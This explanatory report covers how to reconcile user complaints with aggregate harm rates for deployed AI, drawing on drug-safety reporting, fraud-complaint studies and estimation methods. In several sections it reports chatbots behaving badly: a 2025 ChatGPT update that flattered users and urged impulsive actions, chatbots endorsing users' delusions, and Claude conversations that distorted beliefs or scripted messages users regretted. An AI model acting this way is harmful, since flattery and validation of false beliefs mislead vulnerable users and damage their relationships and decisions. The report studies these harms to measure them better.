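# Reconciling individual user reports with aggregate statistics when evaluating harms from deployed AI

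## What user reports and harm rates each measure

Evidence of harm from an AI system in public use, such as a chatbot, a driverless taxi service or a model that scores loan applications, comes in two kinds. Some people who are harmed report what happened to them. The operator or a regulator also counts harmful events across everyone who used the system and calculates a rate. The two kinds of evidence often conflict. Complaints can increase while the measured rate stays flat, or few people may complain even though the rate looks alarming.

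Medicine has dealt with this mismatch for decades. Under a 1986 law, the US government collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and researchers compare them with separate studies of medical records. AI has no system as well established. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no public scheme in mainstream use that pools individual reports about one AI system to evaluate it. Most figures on how reports relate to harm rates therefore come from drugs and vaccines, and they apply only roughly to chatbots.

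A reader who works through the problem in order will be able to narrow down why a set of complaints and a statistic disagree, and judge whether the evidence justifies acting now or investigating further.

### The basic terms

A user report is an account, by a person or someone acting for them, of a harm they attribute to a particular AI system. Filing one requires no proof. VAERS also accepts reports without proof. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run it, explains in *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that most reported events turn out, on investigation, to have no association with vaccination.

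Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations, users, decisions or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that exposure figures are missing in nearly every AI domain except driverless cars, where companies and regulators know the miles driven. The harm rate also depends on the unit of exposure. In Santoro's example, a single hospital stay can set off hundreds of outputs from AI models, so the same ten injuries would give a rate hundreds of times lower per output than per stay.

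A disparity is a gap between groups in a harm rate, expressed as a difference or a ratio. If a lender wrongly refuses 6% of qualified applicants in one group and 4% in another, the disparity is two percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. No single applicant can see the disparity, because each knows only about their own refusal. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) points out that people may not even know whether their own treatment was wrong until someone compares it with how others were treated.

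The reporting probability is the chance that someone who suffered a harm reports it through a given channel. Operators rarely know this probability, and people who misread complaint counts have usually forgotten to account for it.

### From a harm to a recorded report

A harm is counted as a report only if the person affected notices it, attributes it to the system, finds a channel and reports it, and somebody then records the report. People drop out at each of these steps.

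Some harms damage a person's ability to notice them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that people linked to chatbots, all sent to a support group's website. About 40% described loss of insight, where someone no longer recognises that their beliefs are out of touch with reality. Relatives, partners and friends mentioned it more often than the affected people did, by 38 percentage points. This fits the idea that people in this state seldom report it themselves, though the researchers add that relatives may just be writing in about the worst cases.

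The person then has to connect the harm with the system. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report drug reactions. The most common reason, found in ten of the studies, was ignorance, which included both failing to recognise a reaction and not knowing that one can report it. Six studies found complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market. Making the connection is harder for a job applicant whom software has screened out than for a patient, who at least knows which drug they took. Santoro notes that employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening.

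A person who wants to report a harm needs somewhere to send the report. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. When products had a feedback form, its list of problems only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to show how they would report various problems through a prototype. Some of those given a serious scenario at first skipped the thumbs-down button and looked for a menu or customer support, because they thought the thumbs were only a vote. Counting thumbs-down clicks may well miss serious harms more often than trivial ones.

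Most people don't report problems even when they can see how to. *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites a clinical trial in which patients spontaneously told their doctors about 1.5 to 5.1% of drug-related problems. When researchers gave them a questionnaire listing known reactions, the figure rose to between 29 and 49%. The list may have prompted patients to blame the drug for some ordinary symptoms, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless many problems had gone unreported.

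Harms can also go unrecorded when users try to report them. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes interviews with users of AI companions, a few of whom had tried to report harm to the platforms and were deflected, blamed or ignored. One said a moderator sent a "wall of legalese", and another could not post at all because of technical faults. Good-faith screening also removes reports. Morrin and colleagues excluded 52 of their 237 responses because they were empty, duplicate or too thin to use.

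These losses multiply. Suppose half of the people who suffer a harm notice it, half of those blame the system, half of those find a channel, and 40% of those send a report that the operator records. The reporting probability is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5%, even though no single step loses more than 60% of the people who reach it.

### How many reports to expect

The quantities fit together in one line:

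> expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability + mistaken reports

Mistaken reports describe a harm that did not happen, or that the system did not cause. In a hypothetical month, a chatbot holds 10 million conversations and causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, for a total of 1,000 harms. If 5% of the people harmed report it, the operator gets 50 true reports, and 10 mistaken ones bring the total to 60. The number of reports therefore depends on the number of conversations, the harm rate, the share of harmed people who report, and the number of mistaken reports.

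| What changes | Harms | True reports | Mistaken reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Use doubles | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A news story doubles the reporting probability | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| The harm rate doubles | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

If use doubles, so do the reports, including mistaken ones, but the harm rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The news story doesn't change the harm rate either. But a system that has become twice as harmful produces the same 110 reports as the news story, so an operator who sees only the count can't tell which happened. Similarly, Santoro points out that if the national total of reported AI harms doubles in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled.

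The news story in the table is also a simplified case, because it prompts reports only from people who were actually harmed. The CDC warns that when more people hear about side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination, so publicity can also increase mistaken reports.

Dai and Gradu's paper states the relation in probabilities. Let Y = 1 for a person who suffered the harm and R = 1 for a person who reported. Then

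> Pr[R=1] = Pr[R=1 | Y=1] × Pr[Y=1] + Pr[R=1 | Y=0] × (1 − Pr[Y=1])

The term before the plus sign covers true reports, and the term after it covers mistaken ones. Multiplying their sum by the exposure gives the count. The paper also defines a report-to-incidence ratio, Pr[R=1] / Pr[Y=1], which in the worked example is 60 / 1,000, or 0.06. If two groups have the same ratio, the group that sends twice as many reports per user has twice the harm rate, even when nobody knows either rate. Whether the ratio is the same depends on who reports in each channel.

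If the harm were a hundred times rarer, at 1 in a million, and everything else stayed the same, the 10 million conversations would contain 10 harms. Those would produce half a true report on average, against 10 mistaken ones. Nearly every report would be wrong, even though nobody had behaved differently. For very rare harms, we should therefore expect most reports to be mistaken, and this doesn't show that the harm is imaginary.

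Estimating a harm rate from user reports is difficult because the estimate depends on the probability that a harm gets reported, which can vary widely. Fifty true reports from 10 million conversations could mean a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a reporting probability of 0.5%, or 1 in 100,000 with a reporting probability of 50%. Both probabilities are realistic. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) divided the rate of reports in VAERS by the rate found in medical records. For anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, VAERS captured 13% of cases after seasonal flu vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, when officials were actively promoting reporting. They also cite earlier estimates that VAERS captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine and under 1% of rashes after the measles,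 mumps and rubella vaccine.

Severity makes a harm more likely to be reported but does not guarantee it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. So no standard multiplier can convert a number of complaints into a number of harms. The US Food and Drug Administration says the reports in its own drug database cannot be used to estimate how often events occur (*Drug Adverse Event Overview*).

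### What each kind of evidence does well

Reports are a poor guide to frequency, but a good one describes what happened, in what order, and how it affected someone's life. Costa and colleagues note that patients describe the effect of a drug reaction on daily life in more detail than health professionals, whose reports are more clinical. The 185 chatbot accounts contain similar detail. Among the 102 that clinicians coded as describing delusions, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. That suggests a specific mechanism to test. The coding required judgement, and agreement between raters on whether delusions were present was only moderate. Since everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, the accounts can't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused them.

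Reports can also describe harms that nobody thought to measure, which is probably their greatest strength. Rates can't capture these harms, because someone has to define an event before counting it.

A rate shows how common something is and allows comparisons. The Decoder reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A collection of individual reports could not have produced that figure. The estimate includes signs of distress whatever their cause, and many of those people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so it is not a harm rate.

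Comparing reports across groups can change what people think the harm is. After the first Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and the condition seemed to be a problem for recipients in general. According to Dai and Raji's paper, it became clear that the excess cases were among younger men only when researchers broke down the VAERS reports by age and sex.

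### Four ways the evidence can line up

When many users report a harm and its measured rate is also high, the harm is probably real and common. The source of the rate still matters, because if the operator calculated it from the same complaints, the reports and the rate are only one piece of evidence.

When many users report harm but the aggregate statistics look good, use may have grown, a news story may have prompted more complaints, or most of the reports may be mistaken. The statistics may also measure the wrong thing, or average away a harm that falls on a small group. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations had generally looked good, as had an A/B test that gave the new version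 to a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway, users complained loudly, and it began withdrawing the update within days. Its tests measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. None of its pre-release checks tracked sycophancy specifically.

When victims can't see a harm or trace it, as with biased lending and hiring, few reports are likely even if the statistic is bad. A missing or hidden reporting channel has the same effect. Alternatively, the statistic may overstate the harm by counting something broader. Underreporting and overcounting both help explain why one support group gathered only 185 usable accounts in six months when the figure for ChatGPT is 560,000 users a week. Most of those users would never find the group's form, and the chatbot may have nothing to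 do with the state most of them are in.

Few reports and a good statistic might mean the system is safe, but they might also mean that there is no reporting channel or measure that could detect the harm. Reports can also be few because the system has had little use. If the chatbot in the worked example had held 100,000 conversations instead of 10 million, it would have harmed 10 people, and the operator should expect an average of 0.6 reports. If reports arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is about 55%.

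## Judging who reports and who stays silent

People who report a harm rarely resemble the harmed people who don't, because the chance of reporting depends on how much someone lost, where they live, whether they expect a reply, and whether they realise that anything went wrong. Anyone reading a set of complaints therefore has to work out how many harms are missing from it and who suffered them.

### How much goes unreported

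The best measurements of under-reporting come from medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%, so the chance that a reaction was reported ranged from 18% down to 2%. An analyst with 100 genuine reports could therefore infer anything from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, and half of the studies would give a number outside that range.

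Serious reactions were more likely to be reported in some settings but not in others. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a single Australian centre where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, compared with 4% in Canada for one such reaction. Local habits seem to affect reporting at least as much as the severity of the reaction.

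These systems relied heavily on doctors, nurses and pharmacists, for whom reporting is part of the job. Even so, a 2026 review, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, still finds repeated descriptions of underreporting across settings. Chatbot users can report more easily, by pressing a button, but have no professional duty to do so. The 6% figure could therefore be too high or too low for them, and an operator has to measure its own users' reporting rate.

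### What each channel lets through

The table shows who is likely to be missing from each channel. Some rows are based on measurements, but others, especially the one on lawsuits, are mostly inferred from how the channel works.

| Channel | Likely over-represented | Likely under-represented | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | People with a strong reaction, good or bad | People who haven't noticed a harm, and anyone harmed by another person's use | Users judge in the moment |
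| In-app forms | Current users who expect a reply | People who have quit, have no account or can't read the form | Effort, language, low expectations |
| Complaints to regulators | People with large losses | People with small losses, and victims in heavily minority areas | Time, social trust |
| Social media | Failures that are funny, shocking or easy to reproduce | Slow, private or embarrassing harms | Publicity, reposts, campaigns |
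| Lawsuits | People with large, provable losses and a lawyer | People who can't prove the cause or fear exposure | Cost, time, fear |
| Press-based incident databases | Dramatic events and well-known names | Routine harms that no journalist covers | Journalists and editors choose |

In-app forms depend on people believing that somebody will act. Young Post's *Bullying* describes a survey in which 300 students said they had received sexual or gender-degrading comments online. Only 60 had reported the abuse to the platform. About half of those got a response, and the content was removed in 18 cases. Many of the teenagers who took no action thought the harassment wasn't severe enough, and one of the researchers suggested that the poor response could convince others that reporting achieves nothing. This is one small survey, but it suggests that an operator that ignores complaints may receive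 fewer of them, which would make its record seem to improve.

A form's language can also exclude the people with the worst experiences. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. Non-English speakers were the most seriously affected, according to Dai and colleagues. An English-only form would probably have missed many of them. The extension also introduced bias, since only people willing to install it could take part.

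### Complaints compared with lists of victims

Fraud investigators sometimes obtain a list of everyone a fraud affected, which provides unusually good evidence of who doesn't complain to regulators. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses nine cases in which the company's own records identified the victims. Raval, who works at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared those victims with the people who had complained to government agencies or to Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that take consumer complaints.

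Victims complained at much higher rates when they lost more money. In five cases where victims typically lost between $30 and $110, there were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In four cases with average losses from about $500 to several thousand dollars, there were between 28 and 144 per 1,000. Even in the case with the highest complaint rate, at least 85% of victims did not complain.

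Complaints relative to victims also varied by postal area, falling by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0 to 100% and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. In a payday-loan fraud called Platinum, majority-Black areas had 2.85 times the national average rate of victims but only 1.42 times the average rate of complaints. A map of the complaints would have shown the right areas but badly understated how much worse off they were. The effect for Black residents was statistically clear in six of the nine cases, but in a money-transfer scam, residents of majority-Black areas complained slightly more than their share of victims would predict.

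Raval then tested the usual explanations. The gap didn't shrink when thousands of dollars were at stake, even though victims who didn't know where to complain would then have had a reason to find out. It was much the same for the private Better Business Bureaus, where it should have been smaller if people distrusted the government. Hispanic areas with many foreign-born residents had a narrower gap, whereas poor English or fear of immigration enforcement should have made it widest there. Raval concludes that lower social trust, or a sense of exclusion from society, fits best. That conclusion rests partly on ruling out the alternatives, and the data describe neighbourhoods, so they can't show which individuals didn't report. The sample also leaves out any fraud with fewer than 150 complaints, where underreporting would be worst.

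Health research suggests that the problem extends beyond fraud. *The missing evidence* (Harrison, Walton and Manias, 2015) reviewed studies of patients who had experienced adverse events and found that demographic characteristics influenced whether they reported the events.

Who complains also varies by agency. In a separate FTC working paper, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received complaints from Black and college-educated areas at much higher rates than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus did. The CFPB sends each complaint to the financial company and requires a response, which may attract people who want their own case fixed. Two agencies watching the same lender could therefore reach quite different conclusions about whom it was harming.

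### Publicity as a filter

Social media selects for problems that make good posts. The flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was ideal material because it affected nearly everyone and the examples were funny or alarming. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation. The delusions drew no public response comparable to the withdrawal of the update. They suggest this was partly because likes and reposts on X acted as a crude vote count, whereas Reddit's long personal stories read as individual misfortunes. They acknowledge that the delusions were also much harder to fix, which seems to me the more important reason.

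Posts on X also included answers that users had provoked on purpose, for fun or as an informal test. Such posts can reveal a real weakness without anyone having been harmed. Because of reposts and organised campaigns, a thousand posts may trace back to one conversation. Social media can still give early warning. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted this growth almost as it happened, but could not have used it to tell how common such use was among people who never post.

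Lawsuits probably leave out a larger share of the people harmed than complaints to any regulator do. A claimant needs a defendant they can identify, a loss big enough to justify the cost, evidence of what caused it, and a willingness to have private matters examined. Someone who lost $40 has little reason to sue alone. A lawsuit can also combine thousands of claimants, so the number of cases is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

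The contents of a press-based database depend on what journalists choose to cover and then on what contributors choose to submit. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news coverage. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. The reports are mostly articles, so their number reflects how much attention an incident got, and an incident with 58 reports may have harmed fewer people than an incident with one. A handful of contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports, and the most prolific were current or former editors of the database. Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and use it to study how companies and lawmakers respond to incidents. The same caution applies to counts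 of driverless-car incidents taken from the news.

### When users approve of a conversation that may harm them

Thumbs buttons may not be the fairest channel, even though they take the least effort to use. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They studied "disempowerment", which they defined as the extent to which a conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or moves them to act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The potential for reality distortion is severe if, for instance, the chatbot confirms a delusion. There is potential for value judgement distortion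 when a user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, and for action distortion when a user lets it make personal decisions or script personal messages.

The main sample contained 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as technical work. A larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential, and also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action on a false belief. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. In validation tests, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's. This standard is loose for a four-level scale, since a severe case graded as moderate still counts as agreement.

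The separate analysis of user ratings used more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which someone had pressed a thumbs button. For each kind of distortion, the researchers compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up with the baseline share across all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, per 100,000 conversations | Signs that it happened, per 100,000 | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened |
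| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | 76 | 48 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | About 48 | None detected | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | About 17 | 18 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The frequency columns come from the main sample and the rating columns from the feedback sample, which contained some cases of actual value judgement distortion. Severe potential was rare, at 76 per 100,000 conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day that rate would mean 76,000 conversations daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

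Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion higher than average, and this was true for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just that people rate personal conversations higher than coding help. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own. Those signs often included regret. Some users had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude drafted, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

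Ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs showed no such drop and stayed above the baseline. In the main sample, most of these users went on believing. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. An operator that relied on thumbs-down clicks to find harm would catch some of the messages users regretted but would count users who had adopted delusions as satisfied.

The ratings are limited evidence because each one applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Anthropic notes that people who give feedback may not be typical and that the sample probably contains too many conversations at both extremes. The grades also describe a risk of harm, and many conversations graded as risky may have caused none. Still, the ratings were higher, when they should have been lower if users had noticed and disliked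 the problem.

The feedback sample also shows how a channel can change without its operator knowing why. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Conversations may have become riskier, but Sharma and colleagues point out that different people may have started giving feedback, or that users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also make fewer basic mistakes. Complaints about those mistakes would then decline, and other feedback would make up a larger share even if nothing else had changed.

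### Harms that people do not recognise

Some harms, such as false beliefs encouraged by a chatbot, almost never appear in a complaints system because the people harmed rarely recognise them. If only 20% of harmed people recognise what happened, at most 20% will report it, however good the form is. Shorter forms, translations and reminders mostly make people more likely to report harms they have recognised, and do little for someone who thinks the chatbot has revealed the truth.

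Someone other than the user has to notice such harms, or the user has to report them later. Relatives may notice a change, as they often did in the accounts of chatbot delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed. An operator can review a random sample of conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did. It can also contact users some weeks later, because regret takes time and a person who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

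### Measuring the bias in a channel

An operator can use several methods to estimate who is missing from the reports it receives. Each depends on an assumption that may be false, so it helps to combine methods that would fail for different reasons.

Raval's approach, the most direct, checks which known victims of a harm complained, then gives more weight to complaints from groups whose victims complain less often. For example, a lender that discovers a software fault wrongly refused 5,000 applicants can identify them all from its logs and check which ones complained. Raval calculated that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. Heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints per head than areas with few Black residents, but after weighting, their estimated rate of victims was more than three times as high. The method assumes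 that people respond to other harms as they did to the one with known victims. It also can't recover a harm that nobody in a group reported.

An operator that has no list of victims can survey a random sample of users and ask what happened to them and whether they reported it. Arturo Béjar says in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that he led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He later worked as a consultant to its parent company, Meta, where his team ran a recurring survey about bad experiences on Instagram. The Record reported that 13% of users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. A platform can compare a figure like that with the number of reports it received from the same age group in the same week.

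Survey estimates of reporting are reliable only if people who answer resemble those who don't, and if respondents recognise the harm, remember it and are willing to admit it. The harm must also be fairly common. Suppose 10,000 users respond, 50 describe the harm, and 3 of those say they reported it. The estimated reporting probability is 6%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. If the harm affects 1 user in 10,000, the same survey would find one case on average, which is far too few to estimate the reporting probability.

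#### Duplicate reports

When several people can witness the same incident, repeat reports show how readily people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, applied this idea to problems with street trees in New York City. Liu and colleagues prove that first reports alone can't separate a neighbourhood with few problems from one whose residents rarely report them. Their solution is to treat the first report as proof that the incident exists and then count further reports from other people until the city inspects the tree or a time limit passes. The basic estimate is

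> reporting rate = number of later reports ÷ total days watched after the first reports

Suppose 40 incidents in one district attract 100 later reports over a combined 400 days. The reporting rate is 0.25 a day, so the first report of a new incident arrives after four days on average. If 40 incidents in another district attract only 50 later reports over 400 days, the average delay there is eight days. The chance that nobody ever reports an incident lasting four days is e^(−0.25×4), or 37%, in the faster district and 61% in the slower one.

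The city's data covered 223,416 requests from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The first report of a typical hazard, such as a dangerous tree in poor condition, took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For root and pavement problems, which are harder to see, it took 111 and 221 days. At the level of smaller areas, people reported similar incidents three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Denser, richer, whiter and more educated neighbourhoods tended to report faster. The city resolved the most dangerous problems within 2 days of their occurring in Manhattan and within 14 in Queens, partly because of slower reporting and partly because of slower inspections and repairs. Counting incidents per tree would not have revealed the pattern, because areas that reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents.

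The method assumes that people report independently of one another. If a resident doesn't report a tree because a neighbour already has, or neighbours urge each other to call, the later reports no longer measure how readily people report. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the method for public incidents and warn against using it for private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat. It could work for a driverless taxi blocking a junction, or for a software fault that many users encounter. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has one witness, so there are no independent duplicate reports to count.

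#### Overlap between two channels

A related method, known as capture-recapture, uses people who appear in two separate lists. Suppose 300 people report a genuine harm through an operator's form in one year, 200 report it to a regulator, and 30 people do both. Of the regulator's 200, 15% also used the form. If those 200 are a fair sample of everyone harmed, the form reached 15% of all victims, so there were 300 ÷ 0.15, or 2,000. In general,

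> estimated number harmed = (people in list A × people in list B) ÷ people in both

With only 30 matches, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1,400 to 2,500. Dependence between the lists is the larger danger. In every row of the next table, the true number of people harmed is 2,000, and the form and the regulator receive the same number of reports.

| Situation | Form | Regulator | Both | Estimate |
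| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is equally likely to use each channel, and using one doesn't affect using the other | 300 | 200 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Half of the victims never report anywhere | 300 | 200 | 60 | 1,000 |
| The operator satisfies most people who use its form, so few go on to the regulator | 300 | 200 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Thirty people use both channels, but staff fail to match ten of them | 300 | 200 | 20 | 3,000 |

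Suppose half of 2,000 victims never report. Each of the other 1,000 has a 30% chance of using the form and a 20% chance of going to the regulator, so 300 use the form, 200 go to the regulator, and 60 do both. These counts give an estimate of 1,000, which leaves out the half who never report, and the operator couldn't tell from the counts that the estimate was too low. A third list can help an analyst detect some kinds of dependence between the lists, but it can't reveal people who are absent from all three.

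For harms from AI, it seems likely that the same persistent, well-informed people complain in several places and that others don't recognise the harm at all. Both would increase the overlap relative to the number of victims and make the estimate too low. If staff match people reliably and the form doesn't divert complaints from the regulator, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

#### Outreach to quiet groups

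An operator can also find out whether a quiet group underreports harm by asking its members. If speakers of one language rarely complain, for example, the operator could message a random half of them in that language to ask about a specific harm. Suppose staff then confirm 8 reports per 10,000 users in the contacted half and 2 per 10,000 in the rest. Random selection makes it unlikely that the contacted users suffered more harm, so the message roughly quadrupled the probability that a harmed user would report. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the original probability was at most about 25%, and at least three in four harms in that group went unreported without the message.

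This assumes the message brings in genuine reports, not mistaken ones. Staff need to check reports from both halves to the same standard, ideally without knowing who received the message. Better incentives can also get silent users to report. Raval cites research that found Airbnb guests underreported bad stays, but did so less when the site paid for reviews or had hosts and guests review each other at the same time.

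If outreach produces no extra reports, the group may have suffered little harm, or its members may not recognise the harm or may not trust the operator enough to answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that cities send inspectors to neighbourhoods where reporting is slow, without waiting for calls. A chatbot operator could similarly review more conversations from the quiet group, with suitable privacy protections. This can reveal harms that nobody in the group would have reported.

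## Assessing what a single report establishes

Suppose a woman reports that a chatbot told her to stop taking her heart medication and that she ended up in hospital. A reviewer needs to find out four things: whether she was in hospital, whether the chatbot gave that advice, whether the advice contributed to her illness, and whether the same thing could happen to other people. Hospital records might confirm the admission and the operator's log might confirm the advice, while her earlier messages show that she had stopped taking the drug a week before she asked. In that case the chatbot didn't make her ill, but the next person who asks might follow its advice. A reviewer who only marked the report true or false would not record that risk.

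### How drug safety assesses one case

Drug safety specialists have tried for decades to determine whether a drug contributed to a harm, without settling on a method. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* cites a 2008 review that found 34 methods, two of which are in frequent use.

One method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which works with national drug-safety agencies. An assessor reads the whole case and picks one of six causality categories. The choice depends on timing, other possible causes, what happened when the patient stopped the drug ("dechallenge") and what happened if they took it again ("rechallenge"). The table condenses the criteria in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

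| Category | What the case looks like |
| --- | --- |
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping, a specific and recognised type of event, and a positive rechallenge if one was necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
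| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply more |

Complaints about chatbots that arrive without a transcript would mostly belong in the last two rows.

The other method, the Naranjo scale of 1981, replaces overall judgement with ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful", according to LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and liver injury. Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting a drug (+2) that is already known to cause rashes (+1). A doctor records the rash (+1) and rules out other causes (+2), and the rash clears when the patient stops taking the drug (+1). The total is 7, or "probable". If the patient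 took the drug again and the rash came back, 2 more points would raise the total to 9, or "definite". If instead an infection could have caused the rash by itself, the score for other causes would change from +2 to −1, and the total would fall from 7 to 4, or "possible".

A numerical score can make the judgement look firmer than it is. LiverTox lists studies that measured agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The scale's inventors reached a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases. In a later Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, two reviewers using the scale agreed on only 45% of cases, for a kappa of 0.17. Researchers in Liverpool adapted the scale into a new tool, and *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports that seven assessors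 who applied it to 37 published cases reached a kappa of 0.43. Eighteen of the 21 pairs of assessors had at least one extreme disagreement. A sensible precaution is to have two evaluators score each case separately and then meet to resolve their differences, as described in *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*, a review of a rare lymphoma in patients with Crohn's disease.

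### What carries over to an AI system

Most of Naranjo's questions have some counterpart for AI. An answer of "do not know" always scores 0.

| Naranjo question | Yes | No | Counterpart for an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | Confirmed cases of the same failure in the same version |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Timestamps put the system's output before the harm |
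| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | The harm eases when the person stops using the system or the operator withdraws a version |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | The harm returns when use resumes |
| Could another cause explain it alone? | −1 | +2 | Illness, other people, other software |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No close counterpart for one person |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | None |
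| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | The harm grows with hours of use or length of conversation |
| Did the person react similarly before? | +1 | 0 | Similar trouble with this system or one like it |
| Is there objective evidence? | +1 | 0 | Operator's logs, medical records, bank statements |

The questions make a useful checklist, but their point values should not be applied to chatbots, because nothing suggests that a total of 9 would mean "definite" there. LiverTox warns that the scale performs poorly even for liver injury, because it gives no special weight to the details that matter most in those cases.

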